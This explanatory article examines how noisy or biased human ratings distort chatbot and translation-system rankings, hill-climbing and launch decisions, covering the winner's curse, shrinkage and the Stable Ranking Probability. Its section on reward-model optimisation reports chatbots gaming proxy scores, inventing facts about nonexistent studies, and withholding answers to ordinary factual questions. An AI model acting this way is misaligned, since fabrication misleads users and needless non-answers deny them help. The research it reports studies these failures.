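# Hill-climbing and launch decisions based on unstable human rankings

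## How human ratings enter development and launch decisions

Companies that build chatbots, translation systems and search engines pay people to judge whether a new version improves on the old one. Raters score the outputs, and the company ranks the versions by those scores. The rankings guide hill-climbing, in which a team improves a system step by step, keeping only the changes that raise its evaluation score. They also guide launch decisions, in which the company chooses whether to release a system, or one version of it, to users. Ranking stability is the tendency of an evaluation method to put systems in the same order when the evaluation is repeated. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) argue that without it, "there is no reliable foundation for hill-climbing or product launch decisions".

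Researchers at Google note that a human rating study covers only some of the outputs a system could produce and only some of the people who could judge them. Raters differ in taste and severity, so the final ranking can depend on who rated which output. A team that sees a new version overtake an old one therefore cannot tell whether the new version is better or the outputs were assigned to different raters. To measure this problem in machine translation, the researchers devised the Stable Ranking Probability (SRP), the chance that a repeat study agrees in direction with every significant difference found in the first.

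The paper's strong claim about launch decisions is a premise, not one of its findings. An evaluation can be unstable and still useful. Suppose a method picks the better of two versions 60 percent of the time. Two independent runs would agree in only 52 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), hardly more often than two coin tosses. Yet a team that used the method for hundreds of small choices would make progress on average, as long as the average mistake did no more harm than the average correct choice did good. The harm from instability therefore depends on how often it produces a wrong choice and how much damage each wrong choice does.

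### From idea to release

Suppose a team runs a chatbot for the general public. Users complain about long-winded responses, so an engineer proposes training the model to give the answer before the explanation. The team trains four versions that do this to different degrees.

The process begins with a rater study. The team collects, say, 300 prompts, generates an answer to each from all four versions, and pays raters to score the answers for helpfulness. The team then ranks the versions by average score and decides which, if any, to develop further. Hill-climbing consists largely of repeating this step. The team adjusts the best version, collects ratings again, and keeps the adjustment if the score goes up.

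Raters next compare the candidate directly with the chatbot that users already have. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes a similar step for Google Search, in which raters see two sets of search results, one with the proposed change and one without, and say which they prefer and why. The chatbot team uses the comparison to decide whether the candidate is good enough to release. A winning candidate often also becomes the baseline against which the team measures its next idea.

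The candidate then goes into an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares their behaviour or feedback. Google runs such live experiments because rater feedback alone cannot show how people will use a feature in real life. It usually starts with 0.1 percent of people and compares them with a control group on what they click, how many searches they make and abandon, and how long they take to click on a result. To decide whether the raters' preference holds in ordinary use, the chatbot team might count how often users rephrase a question or press the thumbs-down button.

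People make the final launch decision. At Google, experienced engineers and data scientists review the data from all the experiments, legal and privacy experts give their views, and a change launches only if someone can show that it is an improvement. OpenAI puts new versions of ChatGPT through a comparable sequence of steps. Reviewers can reject a candidate despite a good score, but they see only the candidates that passed the earlier steps, and they rely mostly on the numbers from those steps to judge them.

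### Rating formats and the rankings they give

In the simplest format, a rater reads one answer and scores it on a scale, perhaps from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The team then ranks the systems by their average scores. But one person's 4 may mean the same as another's 3. Some teams correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores and dividing by the spread of those scores (a "Z-score"), so that harsh and lenient raters carry equal weight.

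Translation researchers often prefer Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators highlight each error in a text, assign it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and call it major or minor. The translators don't choose an overall score. Fixed weights convert their marks into a penalty, and the average penalty per segment (usually a sentence) ranks the systems. If a major error added five points and a minor error added one, a sentence with one major mistranslation and two minor grammar errors would have a penalty of seven. This ties the score to particular faults that a second translator can examine, but severity is still a matter of opinion, and in this example a disagreement over whether one error is major or minor would change the penalty by four points. Riley and colleagues compared professional translators who had rated the same texts and found clearly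 different distributions of scores. After reading the annotations, they suspected that few of these differences came from careless work and that the translators simply disagreed about which errors were major.

In a pairwise vote, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. A strict rater and a generous rater can cast the same vote even if they would never give the same score. The vote does not record the size of the difference, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. Turning votes into a ranking also takes a further step, because a list of pairwise results does not by itself put thirty systems in order, especially when some of them have rarely been compared with each other.

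Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is the best-known system of this kind. A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns the models' names. To turn the votes into scores, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single score R and lets the gap between two scores fix the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

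A computer finds the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 50 points to every system does not change its predictions. The 400 in the formula and the 1000 that Arena adds to each score put the results in the range of chess ratings, a change Arena describes as purely cosmetic. The leaderboard at first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two ratings after every game, so the results depend on the order of the votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, announced the change to Bradley–Terry, which fits all the votes at once. Bradley–Terry assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale, so no set of scores can reproduce a pattern in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

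In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard with 1527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the rankings. For a gap of 7 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−7/400)), or about 0.51, so voters who compared the two would prefer Carbon about 51 times in 100. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked twenty-second with 1488 points, and by the same formula it would still win about 44 of every 100 votes against Carbon.

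### Noise and bias

A measured score can differ from the quality that a team cares about for two reasons, which call for different remedies. As a rough equation:

measured score = quality + bias + noise

Noise is random error from the particular raters, prompts and votes in the sample. Suppose the second and third of the four chatbot versions are equally good, the team assigns answers to raters at random, and one rater is unusually lenient. If that rater happens to receive more answers from the second version than from the third, the second version comes out ahead. Riley and colleagues describe the same mechanism in translation studies that put no constraint on who rates what. If the team repeats the study, the third version may come out ahead instead. These errors average out slowly as the team adds raters and prompts. Halving the typical error requires about four times as many independent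 ratings.

Bias is systematic error, in which raters reward something other than the quality the team wants. For example, the team may want accurate answers, while the third version writes less accurate ones in a warmer tone with tidier headings. This example is realistic, since LMArena names tone, formatting and emotional resonance among the components of the preferences it studies. If those traits sway enough voters, the third version will win, and collecting 50,000 votes instead of 500 will only make the team more confident in the wrong order. Arena's partial remedy is "style control", which, according to its *FAQ*, extends the Bradley–Terry model with additional features of the answers. This can separate the effect of a trait that somebody has thought to measure, such as formatting, but not the effect of a trait that nobody has listed.

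Whether a preference counts as bias depends on the team's aim. A company that wants people to enjoy talking to its chatbot may reasonably treat warmth as part of quality. The Next Web (2026) describes Arena as a test of whether people prefer an answer, not whether the answer is correct. A stable ranking can still be wrong if raters consistently reward a trait that is irrelevant to the team's aim.

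### Three kinds of wrong decision

A team can adopt a harmful change. The answer-first chatbot might make more mistakes on problems that need several steps of reasoning, because it commits to an answer before working them out. If the 300 prompts include few such problems, the scores can still rise, and the team keeps the change. It then compares every new idea with a slightly worse chatbot, and later comparisons won't reveal the loss unless someone has kept the older version in the tests. An A/B test may still catch the fault before launch, if users notice the mistakes and their reaction shows up in the metrics.

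Rejecting a good change leaves much less evidence than launching a bad one. A good version that happens to draw harsh raters or awkward prompts fails the rater study and never reaches an A/B test that could correct the mistake. Companies can review launches that went badly but have no comparable record of the improvements they rejected, so the public cases of failure are better evidence about harmful launches than about missed improvements.

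A team can also choose the better chatbot and still overestimate the gain. The new chatbot might win 56 percent of the raters' comparisons with the old one when its true rate is 52 percent. Its measured lead is then twelve points (56 against 44), but its true lead is only four (52 against 48). If the new chatbot costs more to run, a four-point lead may not justify the expense, even if a twelve-point lead would. A manager who adds up the measured gains of twenty changes to report a year's progress makes the same error.

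Noise and bias can each cause any of these errors, but random mistakes push a system in different directions from step to step, while a constant bias always pushes it the same way. For example, if raters like tidy headings, a team that chooses changes by their votes will have a chatbot that writes very tidy headings after fifty rounds.

### The scale of the practice

The fullest public count of one company's decisions of this kind comes from Google Search. The latest published figures cover 2023, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* preserves the equivalent figures for 2018.

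| Google Search, per year | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests with raters | 595,429 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments with raters | 44,155 | 124,942 |
| Live traffic experiments | 15,096 | 16,871 |
| Launches | 3,234 | 4,781 |

Side-by-side comparisons nearly tripled in five years, while live experiments grew by 12 percent. Launches reached about 13 a day. If one launch in twenty made Search worse, Google would make about 240 harmful changes a year. This figure is an illustration, because the counts do not include how many launches Google later reversed.

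The 2023 counts also don't show the rejection rate. They work out to one launch for every 3.5 live experiments and one for every 26 side-by-side experiments, but a single change may go through several tests, so neither ratio is an acceptance rate. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, Google said that it runs over 11,500 tests of possible search changes a year and that only a small fraction end in a launch.

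Companies now pay for data on how people vote on chatbots. In September 2025 LMArena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI companies and other businesses analyses of how its voters rate their models, samples of the underlying feedback, and agreed delivery dates. By late June 2026 the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year), according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay according to use, so the figure could fall as quickly as it rose. The company's annualized revenue was $30 million in January. In October it raised $200 million from investors at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

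Developers can enter an unreleased model in Arena under an anonymous label, according to the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, until the rating settles, and then reports the result privately to the developer. It promises to use the same voting method for every model, whether or not the developer is a customer. Arena also tells voters that their feedback "can directly influence which models move forward", and The Next Web reported in January 2026 that AI companies consult the rankings before releases and product decisions. Arena has a commercial interest in describing the votes as influential. Its revenue is better evidence that developers value the votes, but it doesn't show how much weight developers give them when their own tests disagree.

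## What probability theory predicts about choosing from noisy scores

A team never knows the true difference between two systems, but it can try plausible values. For each value, it can use the size of the random error in its scores to calculate how often a study of a given size would lead it to choose the worse system. Suppose for now that raters reward exactly the quality the team wants, so that noise is the only source of error.

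### The chance of picking the worse system

Raters compare a new chatbot with the old one. The new one would win a share p of all the votes that people could ever cast, and p is above one half. The team collects n independent votes and picks whichever chatbot wins more of them. From one study to the next, the observed share varies around p by a typical amount called the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

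With more than a few dozen votes, the observed share follows a bell curve closely. The team picks the worse chatbot when the observed share falls on the wrong side of one half, so

chance of a wrong pick = Φ(−(p − 0.5) / standard error)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose the new chatbot has a true win rate of 52 percent. With 400 votes the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the true advantage of 2 points is only 0.8 standard errors. Φ(−0.8) is 0.21, which means that the worse chatbot comes out ahead in about 21 percent of such studies. With 3,000 votes the standard error falls to 0.91 points and the chance of a wrong pick to 1.4 percent. The same formula gives the other entries here:

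| True win rate of the better system | 100 votes | 400 votes | 1,000 votes | 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 42% | 34% | 26% | 14% |
| 52% | 34% | 21% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 55% | 16% | 2.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A team is most likely to pick the worse of two chatbots when they are nearly equal, which is when the mistake matters least. The average loss is the true advantage multiplied by the chance of a wrong pick, and it never exceeds 0.17 standard errors, or about 0.4 percentage points of win rate at 400 votes.

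The formula assumes independent votes, but votes from the same person are correlated because they reflect that person's tastes. Suppose 40 raters cast 10 votes each, and any two votes from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. The 400 votes then carry as much information as about 210 independent ones (400 / (1 + 9 × 0.1)), and the chance of a wrong pick rises from 21 to 28 percent.

### Sign errors and magnitude errors

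A cautious team might launch the new chatbot only if its lead is statistically significant. By the usual standard, the chatbot's share of votes must differ from one half by more than 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5 percent of the time when two systems are equally good. With 400 votes, the new chatbot would need to win about 54.9 percent of them.

This rule prevents most wrong launches but also rejects most improvements. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size when it exists. With 400 votes and a true win rate of 52 percent, power is about 13 percent, so about 87 in 100 such studies would find no significant difference. The team would need about 4,900 votes to reach 80 percent power, a common target in medical research.

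Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes two measures of this distortion. A sign error (Type S) is a significant result in the wrong direction. A magnitude error (Type M) is a significant result that misstates the size of the effect. The exaggeration ratio measures this as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. In the chatbot example, about 2 percent of significant results would favour the worse system. The true gap is 2 points from even, but a result is significant only if the observed gap is at least 4.9 points. Every significant result therefore overstates the gap by a factor of at least 2.4, and the average factor is about 3.1.

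Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56 percent of the time and other parents 48 percent. The 8-point difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time and would exaggerate the effect about eightfold. This calculation depends on the outside estimate of the true effect because the survey's own estimate is in doubt.

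Simulations had long suggested that exaggeration worsens as power falls, and van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved it in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two measures help neither to design studies nor to interpret results, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size. That suits a launch decision well. If a new chatbot must gain 3 points to justify its running costs, the team can test whether the gain exceeds 3 points instead of zero. The team would still overestimate the gain, because van Zwet and Cator also proved that a higher threshold makes the exaggeration worse.

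### The winner's curse and shrinkage

Teams often choose the highest-scoring of many candidates. That candidate is usually lucky as well as good, so its measured score tends to exceed its true quality. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) is named for the resulting disappointment, which is the same effect as the winner's curse.

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options that are all worth zero, each measured with a standard error of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than the original paper indicated. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the 0.22 first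 reported, and the chance of choosing the best option is 73 percent.

Now suppose the chatbot team tests 20 changes, each against the current version with 400 votes of its own. The noise in each result has a standard deviation of 2.5 points of win rate. Suppose also that the true effects of the changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, so that most changes help or hurt slightly. Measured effects vary more than true ones, because they include the noise:

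standard deviation of measured effects = √(1² + 2.5²) ≈ 2.7 points

On average, the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning change therefore appears about 5 points better than the current version (1.87 × 2.7).

To estimate its true effect, the team can use shrinkage, which pulls each measured effect towards the average of all such effects:

best estimate = average effect + (measured effect − average effect) × spread² / (spread² + noise²)

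Here "spread" is the standard deviation of the true effects. The fraction is 1 / (1 + 6.25), or about 0.14, so a measured gain of 5 points becomes an estimated gain of 0.7. A change truly worth 5 points would be five standard deviations above average, so an ordinary change with a lucky sample is much more likely. The winner also has about a 23 percent chance of being harmful. Choosing it is still sensible, since an average gain of 0.7 is better than the zero expected from a random choice, but a team that knew the true effects would have gained 1.87.

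Shrinkage keeps the ranking the same when every change has the same amount of noise, but can reverse it when the amounts differ. A score of +5 from 100 votes shrinks to 0.2, and a score of +2 from 1,600 votes shrinks to 0.8, so the team should prefer the second change.

The method's weak point is that the team must estimate the spread of true effects from past tests. It can do this by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured effects, which here gives 7.25 − 6.25 = 1. The standard error of this estimate is about 2.4 with 20 tests, which makes the estimate useless, and about 0.5 with 500. A company with a long record of experiments can therefore correct its estimates far better than a new team can.

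Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the curse inflates the top scores on 14 public language model benchmarks. They redrew the test tasks at random thousands of times and reranked the models each time. The top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two models tied for the lead at 79.2 percent, of which an estimated 0.9 points was luck. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. SWE-bench grades answers automatically, so this noise comes only from the choice of tasks, and human raters would add more.

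The winner's curse also affects A/B tests. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as pervasive among experiments that companies select for launch. The curse is also central to a dispute over developers who test several variants of a model on Arena and publish only the best.

### Hill-climbing on noisy scores

With the same numbers as before, a hill-climbing team that tests changes one after another will see the score rise, and keep the change, about half the time. A kept change is harmful if the noise was positive and large enough to hide a negative true effect. For bell curves centred on zero, the share of such changes is

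share of kept changes that are harmful = arctan(noise / spread) / π

which is arctan(2.5) / π, or about 38 percent. The average kept change nevertheless improves the chatbot by 0.3 points, because large improvements are more likely to pass the test than large mistakes. A team with perfect information would keep only the truly good changes and gain 0.8 points from each. The ratio between the two is

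share of the possible gain = spread / √(spread² + noise²)

or about 37 percent. Van Zwet and Cator derived the inverse of this ratio in a different setting, as the factor by which the average size of measured effects exceeds that of true ones. With these numbers the factor is about 2.7.

Unbiased noise therefore slows the climb without reversing it. More votes per change speed it up:

| Votes per change | Kept changes that are harmful | True gain from 20 proposed changes | Share of the possible gain |
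|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 1.6 points | 20% |
| 400 | 38% | 3.0 points | 37% |
| 1,600 | 29% | 5.0 points | 62% |
| 6,400 | 18% | 6.8 points | 85% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 8.0 points | 100% |

At 400 votes per change, the gains the team measured for the ten or so changes it kept would add up to about 21 points, seven times the true gain of 3.

If good ideas are plentiful, a team can make more progress by testing more changes with fewer votes each. With 8,000 votes, it could test 5 changes with 1,600 votes each and gain about 1.2 points, 20 changes with 400 votes each and gain 3.0, or 80 changes with 100 votes each and gain 6.3. The last plan gains the most even though it also makes the most mistakes. On these assumptions, a low rate of correct decisions is not evidence that a team is wasting its time.

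### When the assumptions fail

The most fragile assumption is that proposed changes do no harm on average. If the average change lowers the win rate by 1 point, with the same spread and noise, the average kept change makes the chatbot 0.6 points worse, even though every kept change showed a gain when tested. At 400 votes per change, the kept changes make the chatbot worse on average once the average proposal lowers the win rate by more than about a third of a point. At 100 votes the limit is a sixth of a point, so the plan that tested the most ideas is also the first to fail as the average proposal gets worse.

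Mature systems may well be in this position, since a random change to something that already works is more likely to harm it than improve it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied small language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting. Engineers discard bad ideas before testing them, so their proposals may be better than these, but the result makes it look optimistic to assume that changes have an average effect of zero.

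In theory, the remedy is a higher bar. For a single candidate with independent noise, Hu and Tang give the threshold that maximises the expected improvement at each step:

keep the change if measured gain > −(average effect) × noise² / spread²

If the average effect is −1, the threshold is 6.25 points, and fewer than 1 proposal in 250 would pass. Finding better ideas or collecting more votes would then be sensible.

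A second assumption is that effects add up. Suppose five changes each make answers shorter. The first may help, but the fifth may leave answers too short to be useful. A test against the current version can catch this at the fifth step, but the sum of the separate gains will no longer equal the total improvement. To measure the total, the team has to compare the latest version directly with the original.

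The calculation also ignores the drawbacks of keeping a change. Each kept change brings an average gain of 0.3 points, which the extra computing, maintenance and complexity could easily outweigh. In that case, a team should keep fewer changes even if it is sure they help on average.

Bell curves also treat disasters as extremely rare. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a change that does 5 points of harm would turn up about once in 3.5 million proposals. The rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments included occasional catastrophes, and the bell-curve model overstated the reliability of the scores where such extremes were common. A public launch that does serious harm could outweigh the gains from many small steps, and the averages calculated here are a poor guide to that risk.

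### Selection on a biased score

If raters give every answer half a point too much, the bias is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Bias becomes a problem when the score rewards a trait that varies across candidates and goes with lower quality.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49 percent of the time and the worst 2 percent of the time. The score combines quality with an irrelevant trait, and the worst answer has so much of this trait that it scores highest, followed by the best answer. In ordinary use the score looks informative because it ranks the two common answers correctly.

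Suppose a team draws N answers from this model and keeps the one with the highest score. A single random answer has an average quality of 0.74. With N = 4, the average rises to 0.84, because the selection usually replaces a mediocre answer with a good one. With N = 20, it falls to 0.73, because the candidates now have a one-in-three chance of including the rare bad answer. With N = 100, it is 0.47. The score contains no noise, so a second round of ratings would give the same ranking.

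Independent noise cannot produce this decline under the assumptions used so far, because the estimated true effect in the shrinkage formula is a fixed positive fraction of the measured effect. A higher score therefore always means higher expected quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to interpret an experiment in which quality did fall.

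### Optimising against a learned preference model

During training, developers usually score a chatbot's outputs with a reward model rather than asking people to judge every one. A reward model is a program that learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers adjust the chatbot to score well on the reward model and can test the chatbot against it thousands of times.

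Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied how far a developer can optimize a chatbot for an imperfect score before the chatbot gets worse. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" models. They then optimized a chatbot's answers for a proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model. They did this in two ways. One was to pick the best of n answers, with n as high as 60,000, and the other was reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself to earn higher scores.

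The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α / (2β). Beyond that point, further selection destroys quality. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data postponed the decline.

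These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and the gold model was only an imitation of human judgment. Later work has confirmed the gap between proxy and gold scores, but the gold score does not always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that 41 to 66 percent of the proxy gain had no counterpart in the gold score, which levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to a standard penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where models learned from checklists, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent.

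Wang and colleagues also found that two proxies with the same accuracy in predicting preferences, about 80 percent, encouraged different habits in chatbots. A team could not have predicted either habit from its proxy's accuracy alone. One proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and chatbots trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests. The other gave high scores to displays of diligence, and chatbots trained on it left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

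More preference data allows more optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their proxies were imperfect because they had learned too little about the gold model. More comparisons can fix that, but not a bias in the votes themselves.

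A team that chooses among 20 versions by human votes selects far less intensely than one that takes the best of 60,000 answers, so it is less likely to go past the peak in a single step. But hill-climbing repeats the selection, starting each round from the previous winner.

### Reusing the same prompts

The hill-climbing calculation assumed independent noise at every step. In practice, a team may test every change on the same 300 prompts. It then tends to keep changes that happen to suit those prompts, and luck increasingly inflates the current version's score.

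*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrated the danger with an attack on machine learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and a leaderboard shows how many are right. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that score above 50 percent and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the combined guess should get about 61 percent of them right. On other questions it would still be right half the time, because the attacker has learned something about the 4,000 answers but nothing about the task.

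In general this error grows with √(k / n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers. Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that controls the error by showing a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. This hides small random differences and limits the number of new records, since each must clear the margin. The error then grows at most with the cube root of log(k) / n, so even a very large number of submissions adds little error. A practical version automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

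In a replay of 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test showed that the Ladder does not harm honest entrants, but it did not show that they need it. The Ladder also gives weaker protection if one person can enter under several names. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden answers required grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

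A hill-climbing team could adopt the same rule and keep a change only if it wins by at least one standard error. In the example with 400 fresh votes per change, a margin of 2.5 points would cut the true gain by about 35 percent, because the team would reject many small improvements. On reused prompts, the benefit of the margin might not make up for this loss. Hu and Tang tested several stricter rules in complete runs, and none reliably beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scored higher. They suggest that the simple rule may already become stricter after a lucky win, because later versions have to beat an inflated score.

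After many rounds on the same 16 test questions, the final score in Hu and Tang's runs was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average error in measured progress, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. With human raters, fresh prompts would correct for a version's luck on the prompts used to select it, but not for bias in the ratings.

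## Resampling studies of how often a ranking would repeat

The calculations so far rest on assumed amounts of noise. A team could measure the real amount by running the same evaluation dozens of times, but few teams can afford to. Resampling is a cheaper substitute. Researchers collect ratings once, with several for each output, and draw many simulated studies from them. If three people have rated each translation, one simulated study might use the first person's rating of one translation and the third person's rating of the next, while another uses the second person's rating of both. The researchers rank the systems in each simulated study and count how often the rankings agree.

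Riley and colleagues did this with entries to the 2022 WMT, an annual translation competition. Fifteen English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, counting a human translation in each group, had translated the same 181 documents, although each German translation stopped after ten segments. For each translation, three professional translators from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese marked the errors using MQM, producing about 59,000 German and 79,000 Chinese segment ratings.

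To test a study design, the researchers usually simulated 250 studies that followed it. They compared only studies that used the same documents, because a team usually tests successive versions of a system on a fixed set.

### How Stable Ranking Probability works

The researchers took every ordered pair of simulated studies, treating one as the original and the other as the repeat, and calculated

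SRP = ordered pairs in which the repeat agrees / all ordered pairs

The repeat agrees with the original if, for every pair of systems that differed significantly in the original, the same system scores better in the repeat, even if the difference is no longer significant. To test significance, the researchers shuffled the labels of the two systems 500 times, keeping each document's segments together, and used the usual 5 percent threshold.

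Suppose three studies compare systems A, B and C:

| | Order, best first | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | A, B, C | A over B, A over C |
| Study 2 | A, C, B | A over B, C over B |
| Study 3 | A, B, C | A over C |

Three studies make six ordered pairs. With Study 1 as the original, both other studies agree, because A beats B and C in each of them. With Study 3 as the original, both others agree, because A beats C in each. With Study 2 as the original, neither agrees, because C was significantly better than B in Study 2 but finished behind B in the others. Four of the six pairs agree, so the SRP is 4/6, or 67 percent.

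SRP does not count partial agreement, so it is harsh when a study compares many systems. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs. If a study found 60 significant differences and each had an independent 99 percent chance of keeping its direction, the SRP would be only 55 percent. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict measure because many of their systems were so far apart that almost any study would separate them, and those easy pairs dominated less strict measures. They tried about a dozen alternatives, and all led to the same conclusions about study design.

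A choice between two systems is more likely to repeat than a low SRP suggests. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, resampled the human ratings of 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT's 2016 to 2019 editions. The winner differed between two resampled evaluations in about 6.5 percent of these pairs, and in 6.7 percent of 136 pairs of summarization systems. These are averages over all pairs, including many with a clear winner, so the rate for closely matched systems is higher.

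SRP can also be too lenient. A study that finds no significant differences counts as agreeing with every repeat, because it has no significant result for a repeat to contradict. When the chatbot that would win 52 percent of all votes is tested with 400 votes at a time, the worse chatbot comes out ahead in about 21 percent of studies. Yet by the same arithmetic the SRP is about 97 percent, because about 87 percent of studies find no significant difference. A high SRP therefore means that significant results tend to repeat, but an evaluation with a high SRP can still miss most real improvements.

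### Who should rate what

Riley and colleagues improved stability most by having one rater judge every system's translation of a given document. This roughly doubled the SRP in English–German compared with unrestricted assignment, and it also helped in English–Chinese. A rater who is lenient, or strict about something like legal language, then shifts every system's score on that document in the same direction, which leaves the differences between systems largely intact.

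The researchers also tried giving each rater equally many translations from every system, but from different documents. This cancels a rater's general leniency but not the rater's reaction to particular documents. It made rankings much more stable, though usually less so than keeping each document with one rater. A team that assigns outputs at random can therefore make its rankings more stable by switching to either arrangement, without collecting extra ratings.

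Equal workloads gave contradictory results. In English–German, rankings were more stable when every rater did the same share of the work. In English–Chinese, they were more stable when a few raters did most of it. The researchers explain the difference by how far pairs of raters agreed, which they measured with Kendall's tau, a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

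| Average agreement between two raters | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems on a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Ranking systems on all documents both had rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The Chinese raters disagreed more about individual documents but reached similar overall rankings. A study that relied on one rater for half of the documents would therefore give much the same result whoever that rater was. When several raters shared the work, each saw fewer documents, and the ranking depended more on which rater had rated which documents.

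The layout of the data may have contributed. The Chinese documents fell into two halves, each with its own three raters. In the most uneven design, one rater rated nearly all the documents in each half, so two simulated studies had about a one-in-nine chance of using the same two raters and being almost identical. The German documents fell into seven groups, which made such duplicates rarer. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the differences between raters.

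Converting each rater's scores to Z-scores made rankings somewhat more stable. The benefit was modest when raters had equal workloads and judged every system on each document, and larger when they did not. In English–Chinese, the conversion could recover all the stability lost through unrestricted assignment. Z-scores are therefore most useful when a team has already run a study with a poor design.

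Finally, the researchers compared collecting one rating per translation with collecting two ratings per translation on half as many documents. For the same total number of ratings, one rating per translation produced consistently more stable rankings.

### What simulated repeats have in common

Each simulated study with one rating per translation picks that rating from the same three. Two such studies therefore use the same rating about a third of the time, which makes part of their agreement automatic. A real repeat with new raters would share no ratings with the original, so its agreement would probably be lower than the SRP. This matters less when comparing study designs, since the average overlap is the same for all designs with one rating per translation.

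The simulated studies also share a small pool of translators, one set of instructions and, in most comparisons, the same documents. They can show what happens when these translators swap assignments, but only a real repeat can test what would happen if the company hired a different agency or rewrote the instructions.

SRP can't detect bias either, since a preference that all the raters share affects every simulated study in the same way. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a design that makes the ranking vary less might also move it away from the true one. For example, a company could get very repeatable rankings by giving all its evaluations to one consistent rater with unusual tastes.

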